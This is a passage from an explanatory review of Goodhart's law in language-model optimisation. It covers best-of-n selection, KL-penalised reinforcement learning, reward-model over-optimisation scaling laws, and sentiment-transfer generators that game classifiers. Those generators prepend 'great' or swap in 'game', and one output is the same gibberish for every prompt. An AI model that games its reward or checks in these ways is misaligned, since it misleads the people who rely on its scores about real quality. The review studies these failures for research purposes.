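- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error is, because a large sum nearly always comes from one large term.
- The property's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Precisely, tᵖ × P(property > t)/P(error > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

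They also prove a result in the other direction, for a property that is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper limit. If P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to 0, as it does for normal errors, the average property among passers grows without bound. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a second forum post, had already proved both results.

The same contrast holds for a yes-or-no property. Coding the property as 1 or 0 makes its average among the outputs that pass equal to the precision. As the cutoff rises, precision falls back to the base rate if the error is independent and subexponential, but rises towards 100% if it is independent and normal.

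"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the first post objected that an outcome as bad as not optimising at all isn't very bad. It would still be bad for the shop, because refusals would go out as often as if there were no classifier.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors are heavy-tailed. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the other, smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but sampling gives little evidence about the extreme tail. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found no enormous scores, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

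### Weak and strong forms of the law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the same equation but examines the correlation between score and property within the top share α of candidates by score, as α shrinks. If the correlation goes to about zero, further selection is useless, which the paper calls the weak Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, further selection does harm, which it calls the strong law.

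Most of the results assume that the property and the error are independent. When both are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. When the property lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some point and the average property stops rising. With the same property and a power-law error, whose tail shrinks like a power of x, the correlation turns negative. The average property rises, then drops sharply and ends where it began.

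The correlation is negative because a poor draft needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cutoff. Under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot, so among the drafts that pass, the poor ones tend to have the highest scores. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same whatever the draft's quality, so the correlation falls only to zero.

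Even a high overall correlation between score and property gives limited protection when selection is strict. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on safe selection. If the correlation over all candidates is 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99, it is the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and best-of-20, which in effect selects the top 5%, requires about 0.999. These figures are a rule of thumb for bad cases. When both quantities follow power laws and the property has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1 instead.

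They also ran what amounts to best-of-n by drawing 100,000 settings for a simulated recommendation algorithm. They scored each with a measure of satisfaction that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they see. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting in the sample had a true value of 56,539.

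### Does the error depend on the property?

Independence is the most disputed assumption. In a review below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader calls it implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar cases breaks down in unfamiliar ones, and the reader doesn't expect such a breakdown to behave like independent noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that independence fails in practice. The padded refusal in the shop example shows such a failure, because the model had bad news and surrounded it with thanks, which made the property low and the error large.

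*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that if the scorer's error is independent of the property, drafts that pass are on average never worse than random drafts, at any cutoff. Without independence they can be far worse, even if the scorer is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero at every level of the property. El-Mhamdi and Hoang build an example in which the errors also have the same variance at every level, yet the average property among passing drafts still goes to minus infinity as the cutoff rises. The worst drafts have the thickest-tailed errors, so they account for more and more of the highest scores.

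Light tails do not rescue the result either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the property is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when the property lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At a high cutoff nearly all passers come from that middle band, because only there can an error lift the score. The average property can then never grow beyond 1. (They give the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, since even within the band the better drafts need smaller errors, but the conclusion stands.)

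Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, try to work out what dependence does in general. They redefine the strong law as the case where the average property falls to its minimum, and add a *benign* law, where score and property stop correlating among the top candidates but the property keeps rising. For jointly normal property and error with variances a and b and covariance c, the average property among passers at a high cutoff m is approximately

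m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When a = b = 1 and c = 0, this equals m/2, as in the example above. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that when the property and the error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect. They prove this for jointly normal distributions in which the property has a larger variance than the error, but the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that it does not hold for all light-tailed distributions.

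In the formula, a + c is the covariance of property and score, so selection lowers the property only if the two were negatively correlated to begin with, which a shop would notice on its test set. But the formula assumes joint normality, under which the relationship on ordinary drafts must continue into the extremes, and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't show whether it actually does.

In their heavy-tailed case, the property follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors are tied to low values of the property. Selection then drives the property to 0, its minimum, instead of back to its average. The property falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. It falls like 1/m² for a power-law error whose density shrinks like 1/x³, and like 1/m³ for one whose density shrinks like 1/x⁴. This reverses the earlier result under independence, where thicker error tails did more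 harm. So an operator who knows only how thick the error's tail is can't tell how much damage hard selection will do.

### Best-of-n against learned scorers

*From Curiosity to Caution* describes a common trend in best-of-n experiments with reward models, in which real quality first rises with n and then falls. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the fall in earlier studies of over-optimisation, because the reward models they examined seem to be light-tailed.

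The average true reward does not always fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the turning point in the rise-then-fall case the *hacking threshold*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which best-of-n does no damage. If a scorer overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one.

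A constant error of that kind would still harm the shop, because the shop also has a cutoff. Adding 1 to the log odds of every draft doesn't change which one best-of-n picks, but it lets through drafts that should have scored 0.78. Rejection sampling depends on how many bad drafts score above the cutoff, while best-of-n depends on which drafts score highest. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the related point that how far sampling methods in general fall short of the best possible result depends on both the scorer's ROC curve and the generator's coverage, which is roughly how readily it produces good outputs.

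Some systems use a safety classifier with a cutoff to discard unacceptable responses, then a reward model to pick the best of those that remain. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies how the errors of the two combine. The classifier's false passes determine which unsafe responses enter the pool, and the reward model's errors determine whether one of them is chosen. If the reward model overrates the kind of response that the classifier wrongly accepts, a few false passes in a large pool can supply most of the responses that users see. An operator who measures the classifier's precision on the whole pool would miss this, because users see only the selected responses.

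## Training a generator against a frozen classifier

Best-of-20 makes the shop pay for twenty drafts every time a customer writes. The shop could instead change the generator's weights so that its first draft usually scores high. The standard method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. With a frozen classifier supplying the reward, each round of training has three steps:

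1. Have the generator write replies to a batch of emails.
2. Score the replies with the classifier and turn each score into a reward.
3. Adjust the weights slightly, so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

The next round starts from the adjusted generator. After many rounds, the generator may routinely write drafts that the reference model would almost never produce.

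### The penalty for moving away

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept the generator near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. For a prompt x and an output y, their training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the reward, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model writes y in response to x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the generator in training. The logarithm's average over the generator's own outputs is the KL divergence from the reference model, measured in *nats* (units of the natural logarithm). The constant β sets the penalty per nat.

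Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the generator in the range where the reward is still valid. They also wanted it to keep the text coherent and on topic, which their reward for style did not measure.

### The ideal result

If training worked perfectly, it would produce the generator

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z and substitute this into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

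The ideal generator multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that economists know this formula from logit models of choice. A large β keeps the generator close to the reference model, while a β near zero concentrates it on the outputs with the highest reward. If the reward equals the true probability that an output is acceptable, the reweighting makes acceptable outputs more common, but Gans warns that it can amplify the error if the reward is wrong.

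Rarity under the reference model gives limited protection. With log odds as the reward and β = 0.5, an output that is about 22,000 times rarer than another can make up for it by scoring 5 points higher.

### Log odds or pass/fail as the reward

Suppose the shop uses the log odds of a draft's score p as the reward r. Then exp(r/β) equals the odds p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β, which squares the odds when β = 0.5. A draft that scores 0.999 has odds of 999 to 1, and one that scores 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. The ratio of the first draft's probability to the second's is therefore (999/19)², or about 2,765, times as large under the ideal generator as under the reference model. Both drafts clear the shop's cutoff of 0.9, so the shop gains nothing when the generator produces the first more often.

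Now suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Every passing draft gets the same factor, e² or about 7.4. The ideal generator therefore passes more often than the reference model, but for any given email, the relative probabilities of its passing drafts are unchanged. As β approaches zero, it matches rejection sampling with unlimited attempts.

The choice of reward can determine whether rare false passes come to dominate the generator's output. For example, the reference model might write 1,000 genuine passes for an email, each scoring 0.95, for every false pass, a padded refusal scoring 0.999.

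| β | Factor favouring the padded refusal (log-odds reward) | Precision with log-odds reward | Precision with pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 53 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2,765 | 26.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 million | 0.01% | 99.9% |

The preference gets so strong because log odds have no upper limit. Raising a draft from 0.999 to 0.9999 earns as much extra reward as raising one from 0.5 to 0.91. Using the score itself as the reward makes the preference much weaker. The gap between 0.999 and 0.95 is then 0.049, which at β = 0.5 favours the higher-scoring draft by about 10%.

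A pass/fail reward preserves the mix of true and false passes for each email, but not across emails. In the earlier example, 82% of first drafts about parcels passed, but only 6% of those about refunds did, and most of the refund passes were false. With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.5, the ideal generator would raise these pass rates to 97% and 32%. Overall precision would fall from 92% to 77% because more of the passes would come from refund emails. Lowering β further would move precision towards the 57% seen with unlimited retries.

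### Why real training departs from the ideal

The usual training algorithm is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the generator from its previous version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes PPO as a practical way to solve the penalised problem approximately. Results from Ziegler and colleagues suggest the approximation can be rough. Each β has only one ideal generator, and so only one ideal KL, but their training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β vary, raising it by up to 2% per step when the generator had moved too far and lowering it when it had not moved far enough.

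The ideal formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real generator uses one set of weights for all prompts. An update that makes padding more likely in refund replies may also make it more likely in parcel replies. This can change the proportions of different passing replies to an email, even when the reward is pass/fail.

Another difference is that training can only reinforce what the generator writes. If one kind of passing draft is more common in the early batches, it gets reinforced more and becomes more common still. The penalty pulls the mix back towards that of the reference model, but only weakly if β is small, and not at all if β is zero. With no penalty, any generator whose drafts all pass gets the full pass/fail reward, even if it sends every customer the same padded refusal. If the reward is the log odds instead, still with no penalty, the best generator puts all its probability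 on the highest-scoring reply to each email.

### Amazon reviews as the reward

Ziegler and colleagues used a setup much like the shop's, but with fiction instead of customer email. They trained a small neural network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds as the reward. The generator was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that they had trained further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and continued it by 24 tokens. The classifier, trained on product reviews, was therefore scoring stories from the first round.

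The experiment was partly meant to prepare for work with human judges. A program took the place of the human judge and always chose the continuation that the classifier scored higher. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked almost as well as direct access to the classifier, so a generator can learn to raise a classifier's score from comparisons alone.

They then plotted reward against KL for the smallest version of GPT-2. Generators allowed to move further from the reference model got higher rewards but wrote less natural text. They also estimated the ideal curve by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the trained generators scored clearly below this curve at the same KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. Their reward kept rising at larger KL values, where estimating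 the ideal curve would have needed too many samples. The reward on this plot is the classifier's log odds, so the rising curve does not show that the stories became happier.

Without the penalty, the generator produced gibberish. The paper prints two continuations for each of three unrelated story openings, and all six are the same string, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output. The text varied a little more but was the same kind of gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly". Both generators reached a mean score of about 8.0 in log odds, or 99.97% positive, which is far above a cutoff of 0.9. These are clear false passes, and an extreme case of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect, since hardly any Amazon review looks like that.

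### Human feedback against the classifier

In the next experiment, hired labellers read four continuations of an excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and then trained GPT-2 against it, with a target of 10 nats of KL. They compared this generator with the one trained on the Amazon classifier, using 1,024 new excerpts and the majority vote of three labellers. The labellers preferred the generator trained on human feedback for 77% of the excerpts. They preferred it to GPT-2 without reinforcement learning in 88% of cases.

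The 77% is a preference between two generators, so it does not give the share of false passes. Labellers could judge one continuation more positive when both were positive. The comparison also favours human feedback to some extent, because labellers from the same service made both the training choices and the final judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". The labellers also did not agree very closely. Two of them picked the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks and 62% for two of the researchers.

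Still, the gap is large, and the two rewards measure different things. The classifier had learned how satisfied shoppers write, while labellers were instructed to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator. In one printed sample, the generator trained on Amazon reviews continues a conversation about a local politician with "I love that story. You should read it again." In another, a boy says that a friend is in trouble and has been kidnapped. These samples are too few to show how common such continuations were.

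### Fresh labels during training

Since training changes what the generator writes, Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels. In *offline* collection, people labelled outputs from the original model only, and the reward model stayed frozen while the generator trained. In *online* collection, people kept labelling what the current generator wrote, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

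For positive sentiment, the offline and online generators, with 5,000 labels each, each won half of the contexts. A frozen reward was therefore good enough here, with the penalty on and the generator allowed to move modestly.

For summaries, however, with 60,000 labels per model, the labellers preferred the online model's output for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues caution that training runs vary considerably, so some of the advantage may be noise.

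Fresh labels do not help when the labellers reward the wrong thing. The online summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. Copying did help accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, far more than for the models that paraphrased. But they also suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was quick to do. Labellers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the article to the trained model's summaries.

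Online collection was also difficult to manage, because labelling, retraining and generation all had to run at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by freezing the reward model, training the generator, labelling a batch of its outputs and then repeating the process.

A bug in the researchers' code showed what the penalty contributes. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it happened to leave the penalty still keeping the output close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the generator was now rewarded for low ratings. While the researchers were asleep, it soon came to write only sexually explicit text, in coherent prose.

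### Wedding parties and film reviews

According to a second-hand account on an internet forum, developers at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a language model against a reward for positive sentiment, and the model then steered every prompt towards a wedding party. The stories usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The account is anecdotal, as it gives no scores, penalty setting or count of outputs.

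If the account is accurate, this failure differs from the gibberish because a scene at a wedding party really is positive, so most of these outputs would be genuine passes. The model lost variety and relevance, which a sentiment score does not measure. A shop's generator that answered every refund request with a cheerful wedding scene would have very high precision but would not help customers.

In *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, a course project at Brown University, Anand and Getzen used a similar set-up. They trained GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews, then used PPO to raise its score from a frozen sentiment classifier, a small DistilBERT network trained on the same reviews. On held-out prompts, the mean score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. People did not judge the outputs, so the study doesn't show how much of the rise was real. The generator and classifier learned from the same kind of text,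 and the reward included a KL penalty. Both should have made gibberish less likely than in the Amazon experiment without a penalty.

Anand and Getzen mainly wanted to know what had changed inside the model. Almost every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with its original, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged. The model still had components that promote words such as "useless" and "horrendous". When they multiplied the activations of the most negative components by ten, the mean score fell back to 0.43. They conclude that training taught the model to avoid negative text without removing its ability to write it. Small changes in the weights can change the score a lot, so the shop can't infer from a small weight change that optimisation pressure was weak.

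### How true quality changes with KL

None of these experiments tracks real quality as optimisation pressure rises, because that would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90% of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each frozen proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

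The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score set to 0, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted, without deriving them from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They did make one real prediction. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats.

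Differentiating the formulas shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n score returns to its starting level at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning formula reaches zero again at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b for both methods, so the damage from heavy optimisation grew more slowly. More training data helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, it acted like stopping training early.

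KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning requires much more of it for the same gain. The two looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at the same proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher.

They connect the constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The regressional effect would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. It would not explain why the gold score falls, as the earlier example with normal errors showed. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to the extremal effect. This is an interpretation, since they did not separate the two effects experimentally.

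The larger reservation is that the gold model, which serves as the judge, shares an architecture with the proxies, and the proxies were trained on its labels. If both score padded refusals too highly, the gold score rises with the proxy score and the graph shows no over-optimisation. The gold model may also give wrong scores to strange outputs that the proxies score correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their curves are useful for showing how fast the two models' scores diverge, but they don't measure human approval.

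### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall also occurs with other training methods and other judges. *Direct alignment* methods train a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs to human-written ones, so the judge was again a model.

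*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book on learning from human feedback, describes an earlier test with a held-out reward model. Researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a generator against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised generator still scores highly on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what its users want.

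The true reward does not always fall when a generator is optimised against a proxy, although Lambert's claim that over-optimisation is unavoidable when the reward is a learned model may be right as a warning to practitioners. For *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They knew the true reward exactly and trained on proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That percentage depends on how they chose the worlds and proxies, so it does not carry over to language models.

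Their explanation is geometric. An agent's possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in it. If the proxy and true rewards point in similar directions, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is.

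The most direct revision of the 2022 results concerns data. Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

The K part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The log M part comes from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and they give no information about the others. So the generator can at best pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the largest of N normal values grows only like √(log N). If we take this model literally, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would require 600⁴ of them, or about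 130 billion. More optimisation is also pointless once K is much larger than log M.

In this model the gain levels off and does not fall, because the ideal proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data. A trained reward model has errors of its own, which more optimisation can exploit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than its square root. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests supported the square root of log M over log M. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for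 the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n and the exp(r/β) reweighting to 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, and left training a generator and using human judges to future work. Their experiments could not produce gibberish like Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, because the reference model would have had to generate it.

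## Sentiment transfer and the cues a generator learns

Sentiment transfer means rewriting a negative review as a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of its content. A system might turn "the soup arrived cold" into "the soup arrived hot". Because the rewrite has to resemble the original, a generator cannot do well with the kind of gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got when they trained without a penalty. False passes here look more like the shop's padded refusals.

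Researchers rarely have pairs of reviews that describe the same thing with opposite sentiment, so they cannot simply show a generator the right answers. They do have large collections of positive and negative reviews from sites such as Yelp and Amazon. Many of them therefore train the generator on automatic scores, and they use the same kinds of score to compare finished systems:

- *Transfer accuracy* is the percentage of rewrites that a sentiment classifier assigns to the intended class. With two classes, this is the pass rate at a cutoff of 0.5.
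- *BLEU* measures, from 0 to 100, how many runs of one to four words a rewrite shares with another text. Self-BLEU compares the rewrite with the original review, and reference-BLEU compares it with a person's rewrite.
- *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts the words of the rewrite. Lower values suggest more natural text.

Even a genuine pass can be useless here, if the positive rewrite describes a different meal.

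*Sentiment Transfer using Seq2Seq Adversarial Autoencoders* (Singh and Palod, 2018) compared five early systems using a classifier with 82.6% accuracy on new reviews. The highest-scoring system, at 66.9%, turned "bad management" into "management!", while one that scored 45.5% wrote "good management". One example is weak evidence, but later work found similar problems on a larger scale.

### Why the smallest edit wins

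In *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) use these measures to score a program that copies every Yelp review unchanged. Its self-BLEU is 100 by definition. Its perplexity of 204 is better than that of every system they compared and of the human rewrites (236). Its reference-BLEU of 22.5 also beats every system, because the human rewrites keep some of the original wording too. The program does badly only on accuracy, at 4.1%, because it leaves the sentiment unchanged.

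A generator that starts by copying the input sentence usually loses self-BLEU with every word it changes, and it gains no accuracy until the classifier's label flips. The smallest edit that gets the sentence past the cutoff therefore gives the best combination of scores. Perplexity ought to penalise nonsensical edits, but it averages over the whole sentence, and Liu and colleagues found it too insensitive to a single odd word.

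Self-BLEU also depends on where the edit falls. Liu and colleagues trained a generator with BLEU as its reward for keeping content, and it rewrote the Yelp review "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one" as "great a frozen patty cooked like a home one", scoring 88.0. Their final system wrote "just a great patty cooked like a home one", which reads better but scores only 70.7. Both rewrites replace one word. BLEU compares runs of one to four words, and replacing the first word breaks four of them, while replacing the third breaks nine.

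For their final system, Liu and colleagues used a learned measure of similarity in meaning as the content reward. This measure also scores the worse rewrite higher, but by a smaller margin (94.6 against 88.5). The generator trained with BLEU produced more rewrites that simply start with a sentiment word.

BLEU's deeper flaw is that it cannot distinguish a change of sentiment from a change of content. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built a test set to expose this in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. For each original sentence, they wrote one thorough rewrite that kept the content and one that stayed close to the original wording but contained a factual error. On the sentiment examples, self-BLEU had a correlation of −0.82 with people's ratings of how well the content was preserved. On an older collection of rewrites by actual systems, the correlation was 0.50.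 Self-BLEU can therefore seem reasonable until it is tested on rewrites that change much of the wording but keep the content. The paper also cites Cao et al. (2020), who pointed out that adding style words to the original sentence is enough to game the evaluation.

Some methods search for a rewrite without changing the generator's weights. They encode the sentence as a list of numbers, shift those numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's score, and decode the result back into words. Fan, Li and Wei (2022) warn in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* that this closely resembles a deliberate attack on the classifier and can easily turn into one.

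### "Great" in front of Yelp reviews

Liu and colleagues used the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, as their generator. A small neural network classifier supplied the reward. They measured accuracy with a different classifier, fastText, a simple model that averages over the words in a text. Both classifiers had learned from the same reviews.

In one version of the experiment, the generator received rewards for sentiment and similarity of content, but not for fluent and natural text. It learned to put a strong sentiment word at the front of the sentence and change little or nothing else, as in "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress".

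When Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of every rewrite, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 58.4%, so roughly 37 of every 100 rewrites had passed only because of their first word. Only 4.1% of unchanged reviews pass, so many of the rewrites that still passed must have contained other edits that the classifier accepted.

The problem would have been hard to detect from the usual measures. After the repairs, the final system had slightly lower accuracy, at 94.2%, and the same reference-BLEU, at 20.7. Only its perplexity was clearly better, at 292 compared with 353. When Liu and colleagues deleted the first words of the final system's rewrites, accuracy fell by just 6 points, to 88.2%.

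In ordinary reviews, "great" is good evidence of positive sentiment, because calling something great is part of being positive about it. It is therefore not strictly a spurious cue, but it stops being good evidence when a generator adds it to a sentence that has nothing else positive in it, much like "thank you" in the shop's refusals.

### "Game" and "phone" on Amazon

Some words in the Amazon reviews predicted the sentiment label despite having no connection to sentiment. In the training data, "game" appeared 58 times in positive reviews and 7,548 times in negative ones, while "phone" appeared 8,947 times in positive reviews and 2,742 times in negative ones. A classifier trained on these reviews is likely to treat "game" as a sign of a negative review.

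When Liu and colleagues trained their generator against a frozen classifier on this data, it began to replace nouns. To make "this one does the job i need it for" negative, it produced "this game does the job i need it for". It changed a review of beef bolognese made in the oven to "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". Both sentences are still positive, but the classifier accepted them as negative, so they are false passes. When the target was positive, the generator turned a warning not to waste money on some jeans into a sentence about phones.

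| Source of the rewrites | Accuracy, fastText | Accuracy, BERT | "Game" in rewrites of 500 positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained against the frozen classifier | 83.2% | 70.4% | 291 |
| Repaired generator | 62.2% | 57.6% | 26 |
| People | 43.0% | 51.3% | 1 |

The word "game" did not appear in the 500 original reviews. The paper's count for "phone" is harder to interpret. "Phone" should help a rewrite pass as positive, but the paper lists 190 uses in rewrites of positive reviews and only 4 in rewrites of negative ones. The evidence for a learned cue therefore comes mainly from "game".

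People's rewrites did worst. If we take them as genuine, the fastText classifier wrongly rejected more than half of them, while it accepted about five in six from the generator that gamed it. Part of the reason is that people kept mentioning the same products. "Game" appeared ten times in the negative test reviews and ten times in people's positive versions, but ten mentions in 500 reviews cannot explain such a low acceptance rate. The classifier was also weak in general. When a program copied Amazon reviews unchanged, they passed as having the opposite sentiment 21.1% of the time, about five times as often as Yelp reviews did.

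BERT ranked the three sources in the same order. It was harder to fool, with a gap of 19 points between the gamed generator and people instead of 40. The noun swaps still fooled both BERT and fastText, although neither had supplied the reward. The cue is in the reviews, so any classifier trained on them may learn it, which limits what a held-out classifier can catch.

### Repairs and human ratings

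Liu and colleagues used a different fix for each dataset. For Yelp, they added a *discriminator*, a second network that learns during training to tell the generator's rewrites from real reviews, and they rewarded the generator for rewrites that it could not tell apart. Such a network can easily detect a stray "great" at the start of a rewrite, so the trick no longer raised the generator's reward.

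On Amazon reviews, the classifier itself was the problem, so the repair was to keep training it alongside the generator instead of freezing it. The classifier kept learning to sort real reviews and to give the generator's current rewrites low scores. If the generator relied on "game", the word would soon raise its scores less. The repaired generator still used "game" 26 times in its rewrites of positive reviews, so the repair reduced its reliance on the word but didn't end it. Measured accuracy fell by 21 points, which would look like a setback on a leaderboard.

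Three people then rated each of 100 rewrites per system, giving 1 to 3 points for sentiment, 1 to 3 for content and 0 to 1 for fluency. On Yelp, the repaired system and an older one called B-GST both averaged 2.42 for sentiment, although their classifier accuracies were 94.2% and 86.0%. On Amazon, Tag&Gen had a higher classifier accuracy than the repaired system, 79.9% against 62.2%, but people rated its sentiment slightly lower, at 1.98 against 2.09. The repaired system's lead on all the measures combined was statistically significant on Amazon.

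Tag&Gen put "game" into its rewrites of positive reviews 69 times, and B-GST did so 55 times. Liu and colleagues suggest that several published systems run the same risk, because they also use a fixed classifier or treat words that appear much more often in one class as signs of sentiment. Some of the gains that earlier papers reported on Amazon may therefore have come from finding product names.

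Nobody rated the outputs of the two generators that gamed the classifier, so we don't know their precision, meaning the share of their passes that were correct. The printed examples, the word counts and the test with deleted first words are enough to show that both generators exploited the cues.

### Swapping rewrites within a batch

A system can reach perfect accuracy without writing anything new. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) describe a procedure that works on a batch of finished rewrites:

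1. Run a sentiment classifier on every rewrite in the batch.
2. Pick out the rewrites that the classifier puts in the wrong class.
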